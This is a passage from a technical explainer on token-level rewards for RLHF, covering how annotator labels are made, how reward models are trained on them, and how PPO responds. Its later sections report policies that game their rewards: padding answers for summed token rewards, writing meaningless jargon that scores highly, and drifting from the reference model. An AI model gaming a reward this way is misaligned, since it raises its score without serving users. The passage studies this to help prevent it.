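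Repeated text is a harder problem, because a quotation doesn't identify which copy it refers to. An answer about prime numbers in *TLCR* gives a correct sentence and then repeats it three times. If an annotator quotes that sentence as a poor span, a program that labels the first match penalizes the only copy that belongs there, and one that labels every match penalizes all four. The procedure in *TEXT2GRAD* looks up the start and end of each span as if there were only one possible match. An annotator could avoid the ambiguity by also quoting some of the surrounding text, but the span would then cover tokens that have nothing wrong with them.

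The word scores have a similar weakness. With the prompt that Ouyang and colleagues published, LLaMA 3 returns a dictionary that maps each word to its score. For someone who likes baking, "apple" is relevant in "apple pie recipe" and irrelevant in "apple watch strap". The dictionary holds only one score per word, so if the policy predicts both queries, both uses of "apple" get the same label.

### How much text to label

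Most spans contain words that would be harmless on their own. In "story falls flat", the criticism depends mainly on "flat", but "story" gets the same −1. The policy may learn to avoid mentioning stories, at least until it sees enough good reviews that mention them. In the Reddit summaries that Wang and colleagues used, poor spans averaged about 7 tokens and the longest had 22. They found that GPT-4o's faulty annotations were mostly spans that were too broad or only loosely supported by the critique, and that invented criticisms were less of a problem.

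They also tried to reduce the weight of less important tokens within a span. One rule gave full rewards to nouns and verbs and a fifth of that to other words. Another started at full weight and fell steadily to a tenth by the end of the span, on the theory that early mistakes cause later ones. For a span of $n$ tokens, the second rule gives token $i$ a weight of

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{i-1}{n-1}$$

The table applies each rule to the film review, again treating each word as one token. The last column shows how the policies trained with each rule performed on the Reddit summaries. ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written summary's wording also appears, in the same order, in the policy's summary.

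| Rule | breathtaking | visuals | story | falls | flat | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.291 |
| Nouns and verbs | +0.2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.237 |
| Falling weights | +1 | +0.1 | −1 | −0.55 | −0.1 | 0.253 |

Equal weights worked best, and both alternatives did worse than ordinary PPO, which scored 0.262. Wang and colleagues attribute the first alternative's poor result to errors in identifying parts of speech, and the second's to noisier training. A simpler explanation may be that both rules take weight away from "flat", the word that expresses the criticism in the film review.

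Labelling more of the answer didn't help either. When Wang and colleagues had the AI model consider every token separately, it gave about 70% of tokens a positive or negative label, compared with about 30% under the span method. Many of the extra labels fell on verbs and on function words such as "the" and "of". The policy trained on these dense labels scored a ROUGE-L of 0.196, practically the same as its 0.195 before reinforcement learning.

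That result comes from one dataset and one rather crude measure of quality, so it doesn't rule out dense labels in general. Ouyang and colleagues label every word and report better results than ordinary PPO, though a LLaMA model also judged those results. Search queries contain few function words, so scoring every word probably adds less noise than it would in a paragraph.

The opposite risk is labelling too little. If a summary has five faults but the prompt lets the model mark only two poor spans, some of the faults will probably keep a neutral label, as do the errors that a rewrite misses.

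### Marking compared with rewriting

A model that marks passages directly can reward correct words the policy wrote. In the answer about the Earth's crust, it can mark "oxygen" and "silicon" as good, whereas a rewrite that keeps those words gives the policy no credit for them.

An annotator that quotes passages can also mark a mistake without marking its consequences. For example, it can mark "iron" in the list and leave the later sentence about iron alone, whereas the rewrite had to change both. However, the *TEXT2GRAD* prompts don't include an instruction to do this, so GPT-4o might mark both.

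To rewrite the answer, the annotator has to know that the third element is aluminum. It can mark the error knowing only that iron is wrong, but it then has to decide where the error starts and ends, which people rarely agree on.

Marking passages takes less text than rewriting them, because a rewrite has to reproduce the whole answer. Wang and colleagues report that span labels for open-ended questions took about 40 tokens per answer, while the answers averaged about 276. They spent $72.65 on GPT-4o across all three tasks, or less than half a cent per answer, so cost is hardly a reason to choose between marking and rewriting.

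Omissions are the main weakness of marking, because an annotator can't quote something that isn't there. In a sample annotation from *TEXT2GRAD*, the annotator criticizes a summary for leaving out a writer's fear of having a manuscript rejected, but the spans it marks as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which mentions that fear. The prompt allows this because it defines poor spans to include less important content that could be replaced with something better. That makes some sense in a short summary, where space is limited, but in a longer answer it would penalize accurate statements for a fault that lies elsewhere. If the annotator rewrites the response instead, the missing content it adds at least gets positive labels.

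A rewrite also shows what the policy should have written. A −1 on "iron" makes that word less likely, but the lost probability can go to "calcium" as easily as to "aluminum". The critique may name the right element, but that information is lost when a program turns the spans into numbers. With a rewrite, "aluminum" gets a positive label, and a reward model can learn to score it higher. PPO still can't use that higher score until the policy happens to write "aluminum" in an answer. Guo and colleagues avoided this delay by training their policy directly on the corrected words.

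## How is a reward model trained on these labels?

RELC calls its annotator for every new answer the policy generates. Most other methods first train a reward model on labelled answers and then use it to score the new ones.

### Predicting each token's label

*TLCR* trains a classifier that starts as a copy of Llama-2-7B. The classifier estimates the probability $D$ that the current token is positive, instead of computing probabilities for the next token.

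Training compares $D$ with a target $p$, which is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. The loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log D - (1-p)\log(1-D)$$

In the answer about the Earth's crust, the first "iron" has a negative label. If the classifier gives it a $D$ of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, but if $D$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.11. For a neutral token, the loss is lowest at a $D$ of 0.5, where it is still 0.69, and it rises as $D$ moves towards 0 or 1.

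The classifier goes twice through about 45,000 pairs of labelled texts. During reinforcement learning, its output becomes the reward

$$r_t = 2D - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

### What the score measures

*TLCR* describes $D$ as the classifier's confidence and presents the reward as a measure of how strongly people would prefer or dislike a token. Confidence and strength of preference are different, which we can see by working out what $D$ would be after perfect training.

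Consider every place in the training data where the classifier gets the same prompt, the same text so far and the same token. Let $P_+$, $P_0$ and $P_-$ be the shares of these places with a positive, neutral and negative label. The average target is $q = P_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0$, and the average loss is $-q\log D - (1-q)\log(1-D)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{q}{D} + \frac{1-q}{1-D} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = q$$

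The three shares add up to 1, so the reward becomes

$$r = 2P_+ + P_0 - 1 = P_+ - P_-$$

The ideal reward is the chance of a positive label minus the chance of a negative one. A real dataset seldom repeats an input exactly, so the classifier generalises from similar inputs and only approximates this value.

Quite different tokens can end up with the same reward:

| Token | $P_+$ | $P_0$ | $P_-$ | $D$ | $r$ |
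|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never edited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added half the time, removed half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Usually left alone, sometimes added | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always edited, slightly more often added | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A reward of zero can therefore mean that a token is certainly neutral or that it is equally likely to be good or bad. The training loss is 0.69 in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't train the classifier to distinguish them. A classifier with a separate output for each of the three labels could tell the two cases apart.

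The two zeros are equivalent on average for the policy. The confusion matters more when interpreting the larger scores, because the labels record only whether GPT-4 edited a token, not how much the edit improved the answer. The ideal reward is −1 for a word that GPT-4 always replaces for a slight gain in style, but only −0.4 for a dangerous error that it corrects four times in ten and otherwise leaves alone.

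The size of the classifier's penalty depends on how regularly GPT-4 edits similar text, rather than on how serious the error is. In the paper's examples, the classifier penalises a false statement, "Elon Musk" as the name of the chief executive of Mars. It also penalises "samoosa", which is at most a spelling mistake and is a common spelling in South Africa.

Scores between the extremes are useful because they reflect uncertainty. *TLCR* includes a variant with fixed rewards, in which a token gets 0 if neither $D$ nor $1-D$ reaches 0.6, and otherwise gets +1 or −1. The fourth token in the table would then get +1, five times its average label. Losing this uncertainty may be why the fixed rewards produced a worse policy than the continuous ones.

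The average label can also differ from zero. In the Earth's crust pair, the two texts have 120 tokens in total, 18 labeled positive and 8 labeled negative. If the whole dataset had the same proportions, a classifier that had learned nothing about content would do best by giving every token a reward of about +0.08. A 300-token answer would then get a total reward of about 25, regardless of its quality.

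### What the classifier doesn't see

The annotator reads the whole answer before editing it, but the classifier scores each token using only the prompt and the text up to and including that token.

Suppose a rejected answer begins "There are three reasons" and then gives only two. GPT-4 might fix this by changing "three" to "two", which puts a negative label on "three". The classifier scores "three" without access to the later text, so it can't detect that the third reason is missing. Most other answers that begin this way do give three reasons, and their "three" is labeled neutral. If the label is −1 in one case out of twenty and 0 in the rest, the ideal reward is the average, −0.05, in every case. The faulty answer therefore gets almost no penalty for the word, and the sound answers get the same small penalty without deserving it.

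The classifier can't use later text when it scores a token because it is built on a language model that processes text from left to right. This design lets it score every token in a single pass through the answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the restriction. PPO usually collects complete answers before it updates the policy, so a reward model could use the later text as well.

The classifier can't tell whether a rewrite kept a correct word or added it, and can only learn that statements of this kind are often additions. This also has some good effects. In the example about Mars, the classifier scores the accurate words after the wrong year as positive, so the policy gets credit for words that a minimal rewrite would have left neutral.

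Repeated text also becomes easier to detect. The classifier has no reason to penalise the first copy of a sentence, but it has already read that copy by the time it reaches the second. This probably explains why it penalised only the later copies in the answer about prime numbers.

### Comparing an answer with its rewrite

Xu and colleagues don't train their reward model to predict labels. They keep the Bradley-Terry loss of the standard recipe and change how the model arrives at an answer's score. The model gives each token a score $r_t$, again based only on the text up to that token, and the score of an answer with $T$ tokens is the average:

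$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Each training pair consists of an original answer $y$ and Claude 2's rewrite $\tilde{y}$, which counts as the better one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(R(\tilde{y}) - R(y))$.

To see which tokens this trains, write $\tilde{T}$ for the length of the rewrite and $\tilde{r}_t$ for its token scores, and separate the tokens the rewrite kept from those it changed. The difference between the two averages is

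$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\tilde{T}}\sum_{\text{kept}}\tilde{r}_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{kept}} r_t}_{\text{kept tokens}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\tilde{T}}\sum_{\text{new}}\tilde{r}_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{removed}} r_t}_{\text{changed tokens}}$$

If each kept token has the same score in both texts and the texts are equally long, the first part is zero. Only the changed tokens remain, and training raises the scores of the new ones and lowers the scores of the removed ones. Xu and colleagues offer this shortened loss as an approximation and say they have no rigorous proof that it allocates rewards well.

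Their definition of a kept token compares the texts position by position, so a single inserted word would shift everything after it and make most later tokens count as changed. An alignment, such as the one used to calculate the edit distance, avoids this.

**Equal length.** The Earth's crust pair has 55 tokens before the rewrite and 65 after it, with 47 in common. Suppose every new token scores +1, every removed token −1 and every kept token $c$. The changed tokens contribute 18/65 + 8/55, or 0.42. The kept tokens contribute $47c\,(1/65 - 1/55)$, or $-0.13c$. If $c$ is close to zero, dropping the kept tokens does no harm. If $c$ is 1, the shortened loss omits a term nearly a third as large as the changed tokens' contribution.

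The full loss doesn't determine $c$, because adding a constant to every token's score raises both averages equally and doesn't change their difference. In the shortened loss, adding 1 to every score would increase the rewrite's lead by 0.13, because 28% of the rewrite's tokens are new while only 15% of the original's tokens were removed. Training on the shortened loss therefore pushes all scores upwards whenever rewrites add more text than they remove.

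Adding a constant to every token's score can matter a lot in PPO, which scores each token separately and adds up the scores, even if the constant hardly matters in an average. If every token gets an extra 0.1, writing 100 more tokens adds an extra 10 points to the total.

A token's score depends on the text before it, so an edit can change the scores of the tokens that follow. In the rewrite that only corrects "largest" in the Mercury sentence, the first three words have identical text before them in both versions, so their scores must cancel. The eleven words after the edit can have different scores.

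Suppose one reward model gives "smallest" +1, "largest" −1 and every other word 0. A second model gives the final word "Sun" +1 in the correct sentence and −1 in the wrong one, and every other word 0. Both models score the correct sentence 2/15 higher than the wrong one, so the full loss is 0.63 for both, even though the first model's rewards mark the mistake and the second model behaves like an ordinary sequence-level reward model.

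The shortened loss, unlike the full one, can assign the blame to the edited word, because it leaves out kept tokens such as "Sun". But this also leaves the kept tokens without a target, so the network can give them any score. The classifier in *TLCR* is instead trained to give neutral tokens a score of 0.

Averaging also increases the pressure to exaggerate a single error as the answer gets longer. For the rewrite of the Mercury sentence to lead by 2 points, "smallest" would have to score 30 points more than "largest", assuming the other words score the same in both versions. In a 300-token answer with one changed token, the gap would have to be 600 points. The loss does not limit the scores to a fixed range.

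Xu and colleagues report that a reward model trained on the edited answers scored the better answer higher in 85.2% of their evaluation pairs, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original preference pairs. Training took 0.3 hours on eight A100 GPUs, up from 0.2 with the original pairs. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the evaluation pairs also contained rewrites. If they did, the first model was tested on the same kind of comparison it was trained on. The figures also measure only scores for whole answers, so a model that assigned all its reward to the last word could do equally well.

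### Giving edited tokens more weight

A less drastic option is to keep all tokens in the comparison but give the edited ones more weight. Grammar correction is a natural place to try this, since most of a corrected sentence is identical to the original. *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* gives edited tokens higher weights when training the policy directly on preference pairs. The Edit-Aware Reward Model, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, uses such weights in its comparison loss.

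The Mercury sentence shows why weighting helps. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which the edited word counts five times and each of the other fourteen words once. The model that located the mistake now gives the rewrite a lead of 10/19, while the model that scored only "Sun" gives it a lead of 2/19. The losses are 0.46 and 0.64, so training favours the first model. Unlike the shortened loss, this loss also doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. But if the annotator replaced a good word, weighting makes the model learn to penalise that word more strongly.

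*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) trains a reward model, SURE, with both comparison and classification losses. SURE takes a sentence and a proposed correction and outputs an overall score and separate scores for grammaticality, faithfulness and fluency. Each score is trained with a comparison loss on preference pairs. Another loss trains SURE to predict whether the correction has resolved each marked error in the original sentence.

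These predictions are an extra training task, meant to make the overall score depend less on how fluent a correction sounds, and are not used as token rewards. In this task, a correction can resolve an error in any suitable wording, whereas edit labels depend on one particular rewrite.

### Scoring tokens by trying to rewrite them

In RLMEC, Chen and colleagues use a rewriter, a smaller model trained on Claude 2's corrections, as the reward model. Claude 2 corrects the policy's own wrong solutions to mathematics problems and other reasoning questions, using a correct reference solution and worked examples that people wrote. The rewriter receives the same question, reference solution and wrong solution, and is trained with the usual language-model loss, $-\log P$ for each token of the desired output.

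The rewards come from the probabilities this model computes when rewriting. A program gives it the question, the reference solution and the policy's complete solution. It then goes through the policy's solution as if it were the rewrite and records the probability of each token. A model trained to make minimal edits should give a high probability to a token it would keep and a low one to a token it would replace. The raw reward is

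$$P(t_j \mid \text{question, reference, solution, earlier tokens}) - 0.5$$

Chen and colleagues then clip this value to between −0.1 and 0 if the solution is wrong, and to between 0 and 0.5 if it is right:

| Probability of the token | Raw reward | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | +0.48 | 0 | +0.48 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0 |

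In a wrong solution, the policy is penalized for suspicious tokens and gets zero reward for the rest. In a right solution, there is little to rewrite, so nearly every token should have a high probability and a reward close to 0.5, including words like "the". The rewards therefore do little to show which tokens made the solution right.

One of the paper's examples is to find the missing number in the series 1.25, 7.5, blank, 270, 1620. The policy's solution is correct that each number is six times the one before, but gives 65 as the answer instead of 45. Chen and colleagues contrast their rewards with those from a version of PPO that uses a value function. That version gave the earlier, correct words lower rewards than the later ones.

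Because the reward model reads the whole solution, it can penalise an early token for a problem that appears only later. For example, if an answer starts by mentioning three reasons but gives only two, the model could give "three" a low probability. The model is also given the correct solution, so it can recognise errors it couldn't have found unaided. However, every training question needs a reference solution, which is realistic for exam questions but much less so for open-ended requests.

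The probabilities are less reliable after the first mistake. The model is trained to output corrected solutions, so the earlier tokens it conditions on during training are right. When it scores a wrong solution, the earlier tokens include the error it would have removed, and it has to judge how to continue from a mistake. The second "Iron" in the Earth's crust answer has a similar problem. A token can also have a low probability because several wordings would have been equally good.

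On the question-answering tasks, the smaller model's rewrites were about as accurate as Claude 2's, with slightly fewer edits. This is encouraging, but both models were given the correct solution, so the result is weak evidence about whether a small model can find errors by itself.

A larger reward model didn't always help. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.1% on these tasks with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 61.3% with a 13-billion-parameter one. But the 13-billion-parameter policy did better with the larger reward model (68.6% against 66.4%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward model built from the same base model as the policy can give more suitable feedback because its distribution over text is closer to the policy's.

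RLMEC trains the policy with token rewards and also trains it to imitate the reward model's rewrites, with extra weight on the tokens that changed. Without the imitation training, the 13-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 58.2% to 7.4%, so any benefit from RLMEC can't be credited to the token rewards alone.

### Writing the labels as text

The reward model that Wang and colleagues train, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also reads the whole answer, but without a reference solution. Write $z$ for the critique and list of spans it produces, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. The loss is

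$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x, y)$$

The loss weights every output token equally. For "oxygen, silicon, and iron", the critique might take forty tokens, while the list of poor spans contains only one word, "iron". Getting that word wrong adds no more to the loss than an equally surprising word in the critique, although only the list determines the reward. But the critique comes first, so the model can use it when choosing the spans. If the critique says that the third element should be aluminum, "iron" is an easy choice.

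Writing the spans out also removes the gradations that a classifier provides. If the model is 60% sure that "iron" belongs in the list, a classifier would give the word a moderate penalty. A written list either includes the word, for a reward of −1, or omits it, for a reward of 0. Averaging several lists would restore the gradation but require more computation.

Wang and colleagues measured how well the trained model reproduced GPT-4o's labels. For negative tokens, the results varied greatly by task:

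| Task | Share of the model's negative tokens that GPT-4o also marked | Share of GPT-4o's negative tokens that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 84% | 71% |
| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| Open-ended questions | 46% | 22% |

The paper argues that false alarms do more damage than omissions, because a reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while a missing reward only leaves it with less to learn from. That is reasonable, but false alarms were common on open-ended questions, where more than half of the penalties fell on tokens that GPT-4o hadn't marked as poor.

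The result for code is surprisingly good, since GPT-4o had the test results when it wrote its labels, while the smaller model gets only the problem and the program, according to the paper's formula. The smaller model therefore has to infer where the code fails. Bugs are probably easier to spot in a program than weaknesses are in an essay-like answer.

Some of the disagreement on open-ended questions may also be harmless. GPT-4o was instructed to list only the most essential spans, so the smaller model may sometimes have marked a real flaw that GPT-4o left out as less important.

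## What happens when a model is trained against token rewards?

In PPO, a token's update depends on its return and on the value function's prediction, so a label of −1 can have quite different effects depending on the rewards that follow.

### Returns in a five-token answer

Suppose a user asks for three words that describe Mercury, and the policy answers "Large, rocky, airless". Mercury is rocky and has almost no air, but it is the smallest planet. Count each word and comma as one token, and give "Large" −1 and the two correct words +1 each. These labels add up to +1, so suppose an ordinary reward model also gives the whole answer +1. Without discounting, the returns are:

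| | Large | , | rocky | , | airless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token rewards | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Return | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Single final reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Return | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

"Large" has a return of +1 either way, because the two later rewards outweigh its own −1. If PPO used returns alone, it would make the mistake more likely even with perfect labels.

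The value function corrects this. Suppose the policy starts with "Small" half the time and "Large" half the time, and always continues the same way. The two answers' token rewards total 3 and 1, so the value function should be 2 at the start. After the first word, the remaining token rewards add up to 2 whichever word the policy chose. The advantage of "Large" is then −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, and the other four tokens have an advantage of zero.

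With a single final reward, a perfect value function gives the same advantages as token rewards, because the expected return drops from 2 to 1 when the policy writes "Large". If the value function still predicts 2 after "Large", the shortfall appears only at the end, and "airless" gets the −1 advantage. Token labels therefore help less as the value function improves.

### Do token rewards triple the credit for early tokens?

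PPO usually passes some of a late surprise back to earlier tokens through generalized advantage estimation. Write $d_k$ for the one-step advantage at token $k$. The estimate for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, d_k$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95 and the value function has missed the mistake, "Large" gets 81% of the penalty that appears at "airless". The three tokens between them get 86% to 95%, although they did nothing wrong.

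Wang and colleagues use this formula to argue that token-level feedback is "nearly 3× more effective for early credit assignment". They compare a reward paid at token $k$ with the same reward paid at the last token, $T$. For token $k$, the immediate reward has $(\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$ times the weight of the delayed one. This factor is 2.8 when token $k$ is 20 tokens before the end and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95.

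Other settings give very different factors:

| $\gamma\lambda$ | 5 tokens before the end | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The derivation also holds the value function constant, which removes the part of PPO that would narrow the gap. In the Mercury example, a trained value function gave "Large" an advantage of −1 under both schemes, so the factor there was 1. A developer could also raise $\lambda$ towards 1 to give early tokens more of the final reward, though this would make the estimates noisier. So the figure of three describes how a formula weights rewards under particular settings and doesn't measure how much better the policy learns.

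Wang and colleagues also claim that token rewards increase the better answer's lead in advantage whenever that answer earns more at any token before the last. This isn't always true. For example, the Mercury answer "Large, rocky, airless" earns 1 more in total than an answer of five neutral tokens, and it earns more at "rocky". But its lead at the first token is 0.72 with token rewards and 0.81 with a final reward. The lead is smaller with token rewards because the early mistake counts in full, which is how token rewards should work.

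### When added rewards leave the goal unchanged

The total reward was the same under both schemes in the Mercury example. Real token labels don't guarantee this, and if the totals differ, training may optimize the policy for a different goal.

This problem is older than language models. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting them. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several such bugs to the form of the added rewards and shows which form avoids them.

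Their solution assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Going round in a loop no longer pays, because whatever the agent gains on the way up it loses on the way down. For a language model, $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished answer. When we add up the discounted extra rewards, all the potentials in between cancel:

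$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If every finished answer has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it can't change which answer is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary, because without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy receive the highest total reward.

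Token labels fail this condition at the end of the answer, even when each label depends only on the text up to its token. If $\Phi$ is the sum of the labels so far and $\gamma$ is 1, each such label is exactly the change in $\Phi$. But $\Phi$ must also be zero at the end of every answer, and the sum of the labels differs between answers. Labels from an annotator that reads the whole answer fail even earlier, because the same beginning can get different labels depending on how the answer continues.

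A simple repair is to subtract the sum of the labels from the last token's reward, so that the labels contribute nothing to the total. If the labels add up to −1, for example, the last token's reward goes up by 1. The labels can then speed up learning without changing the goal. But this makes sense only if the policy is also trained on an overall score. *TLCR*, Xu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all replace the overall score with token rewards, leaving the KL penalty as the only other part of the reward. If they subtracted the sum at the end, the token rewards for every answer would add up to zero.

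Another approach divides the overall score among the parts of the answer. Zhang describes a method that gives each part its Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. These values add up to the overall score, and Zhang states a theorem that using them as rewards doesn't change the best policy.

Whether the goal should stay unchanged depends on how good the overall score is. If the ordinary reward model misses factual errors that the annotator model catches, the labels should change what the policy is optimized for. The problem is unintended changes, the most predictable of which is a change in response length.

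### Why longer answers can earn more

If token rewards average 0.1, a 100-token answer earns 10 points and a 200-token answer earns 20, even if the longer answer is no better. Discounting would limit this effect, but Zhang notes that developers typically set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 when they train language models.

Xu and colleagues train their reward model to rank answers by average token score, but PPO maximises the sum. If a 100-token answer averages 0.15 and a 200-token answer averages 0.1, the reward model ranks the shorter one higher, while PPO favours the longer one because its total is 20 rather than 15. Dividing every token's reward by the answer's length would restore the original ranking, but it would also make each token's reward in a long answer very small.

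*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which trains models from example answers without preference data, found that answers grew uncontrollably long when every token received its own reward. The marker that ends an answer received no distinctive reward, so the model could get more total reward by continuing than by stopping. Giving the whole reward at the end marker solved the problem but removed the token-level signal.

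*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that ordinary PPO training, without token rewards, can also produce excessively long answers. One policy's answer covered Caribbean travel at length but omitted the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user wanted. However, this happens with an ordinary reward model only if it gives longer answers higher scores, whereas summed token rewards favour length whenever the average token reward is above zero.

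### Removing the positive or negative rewards

In an ablation in *TLCR*, the policy's answers grew longer when it received only token rewards of zero or above, and shorter when it received only those of zero or below.

Both results follow from adding up the token rewards. Without negative rewards, an extra token can never lower the total, so the reward doesn't discourage the policy from writing up to the length limit. The total can't exceed zero if there are no positive rewards, and the policy most reliably avoids penalties by writing as little as possible.

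In both versions, the policy also moved much further from its starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model, rose sharply. *TLCR* describes this as reward hacking, meaning the policy raised its score without writing better answers, and recommends keeping both positive and negative rewards.

Keeping both positive and negative rewards removes the two extremes, but it doesn't guarantee that the average reward per token is zero. *TLCR* scored the answers of a policy trained with ordinary PPO, and its classifier gave them 17.0 on average. No token can receive more than 1, so this must be a total over many tokens. It suggests that ordinary text received a positive reward. If so, adding more of that text would still increase the total.

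The same comparison offers some reassuring evidence that, at least on this dataset, graded token rewards train the policy towards much the same goal as the overall score. An ordinary reward model gave the *TLCR* policy an average score of 4.13, close to the 4.28 it gave the policy trained to maximise that score. The variant with fixed rewards ended up further from that goal, with an average of only 3.04.

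### Limiting drift and length

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. The right strength varies a lot. That study tried coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5 and adjusted them by hand. Wang and colleagues started at 0.2 for summaries, 0.07 for code and 0.05 for open-ended questions, then let the coefficient adapt during training to keep the divergence near a target.

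The penalty is weak against padding, because padding can be ordinary text. Suppose the reference model would end an answer at a certain point with a probability of 90%, but the policy always continues. The penalty for continuing is about 2.3 times the coefficient, or 0.23 points with *TLCR*'s value of 0.1. If the policy then writes 100 unsurprising tokens that are rewarded with 0.1 each, it gains 10 points. Even if the penalty subtracted 0.23 after each of ten extra sentences, the padding would still increase the total reward.

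A length penalty addresses the problem more directly. In the version tested in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, the reward becomes

$$\hat r = r + \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is the maximum length and $\sigma$ is a running average of how much rewards vary within a batch. With $N$ at 250, its value for dialogue, going from 100 to 200 tokens costs $0.4\sigma$. This penalty was designed for a single score per answer. To cancel the 10 points from the example above, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 25. A strong length penalty would also discourage additions that an answer needs.

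The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports a finding that adding up rewards for reasoning steps is a primary cause of reward hacking. The proposed alternative sets the value of a state to the smallest future reward instead of the total. Applied to token rewards, this would prevent a model from making up for a token at −1 by padding the answer with tokens at +0.1.

Valuing an answer by its lowest reward makes sense for a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. It is riskier with token labels, because a single false alarm from the reward model would determine the value of an otherwise good answer. A token reward model also makes many more judgements per answer than a step reward model, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm.

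### Combining token rewards with the overall score

Cao and colleagues keep the overall score and add the critic's labels to it. The reward for each token is

$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{overall}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{critic}}$$

where the overall score arrives only at the last token. They set $\alpha_1$ to 1 in all three tasks and $\alpha_2$ to 0.2 for positive sentiment, 0.5 for reducing toxicity and 0.1 for summaries.

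In the film review that praised "breathtaking visuals" and said the "story falls flat", the overall score was −2. With a weight of 0.2, the return is −2.2 at "breathtaking" and −2.6 at "story". The labels make the return less negative for the praise than for the criticism, but both returns are still negative because the overall score makes up most of each.

Token labels can have a large influence even at a small weight, because they add up. The overall reward for toxicity runs from 0 to 1, so at a weight of 0.5, two marked tokens subtract as much as the difference between the most and least toxic text. For summaries, a seven-token flaw subtracts 0.7 points at a weight of 0.1, while ordinary PPO raised the average overall score by only 0.9 points over all of training.

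Cao and colleagues cite the work on potentials, but their labels don't meet its condition, so the token rewards can change the goal of training. Suppose each positive token adds 0.2 to a review's overall score. A review with an overall score of 3 and two positive tokens gets a total reward of 3.4, while one with an overall score of 2 and ten positive tokens gets 4. Training would favour the second review, even though its overall score is lower.

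In the toxicity and summary tasks, the critic only marks faults, and *TLCR*'s ablation suggests that training on such labels alone would shorten the answers. The overall score also has to counteract this. It should do so for summaries, since people tend to dislike a summary that leaves out the main point. A toxicity score doesn't measure content, so it offers much less protection against short answers.

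### Labelling what the policy writes now

If a reward model is trained before reinforcement learning, its training data may not include any answers from the policy it scores. *TLCR* takes its training answers from a dataset published in 2022, a year before the release of Llama 2, on which its policy is based. Wang and colleagues trained their code reward model on programs written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, then used it to score programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may well make different mistakes.

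The mismatch can grow during training because the policy moves towards whatever scores highly. In one failure reported in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model gave a mostly meaningless answer full of technical and aerospace terms. A token-level model might be easier to exploit in this way, since it can reward each impressive word separately.

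*TLCR* acknowledges that its fixed dataset may cause a mismatch and leaves repeated updates of the reward model to future work. Each update would involve sampling new answers from the current policy, labelling them with the annotator model, and retraining the reward model before policy training continues. At the prices Wang and colleagues paid, labelling 10,000 new answers would cost less than $50, so retraining the reward model and pausing policy training would probably cost more.

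RELC labels every new answer anyway, though Cao and colleagues suggest also training the critic further as the policy improves.

Updating the reward model also changes the rewards, and the value function needs time to catch up because it has learned to predict the old ones. *Length Value Model* (2026) points out that even the guarantee protecting methods that use potentials assumes the potential stays fixed while the policy trains, so it no longer applies directly if both change together.

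New labels can correct only the faults that the annotator marks. The prompt by Wang and colleagues lets the annotator mark at most two poor spans. If the policy has learned to pad its summaries with accurate but unnecessary sentences, any padding outside those spans would be neutral. The policy would stop earning a reward for that padding but would not be penalized for it.

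## Do models trained this way turn out better?

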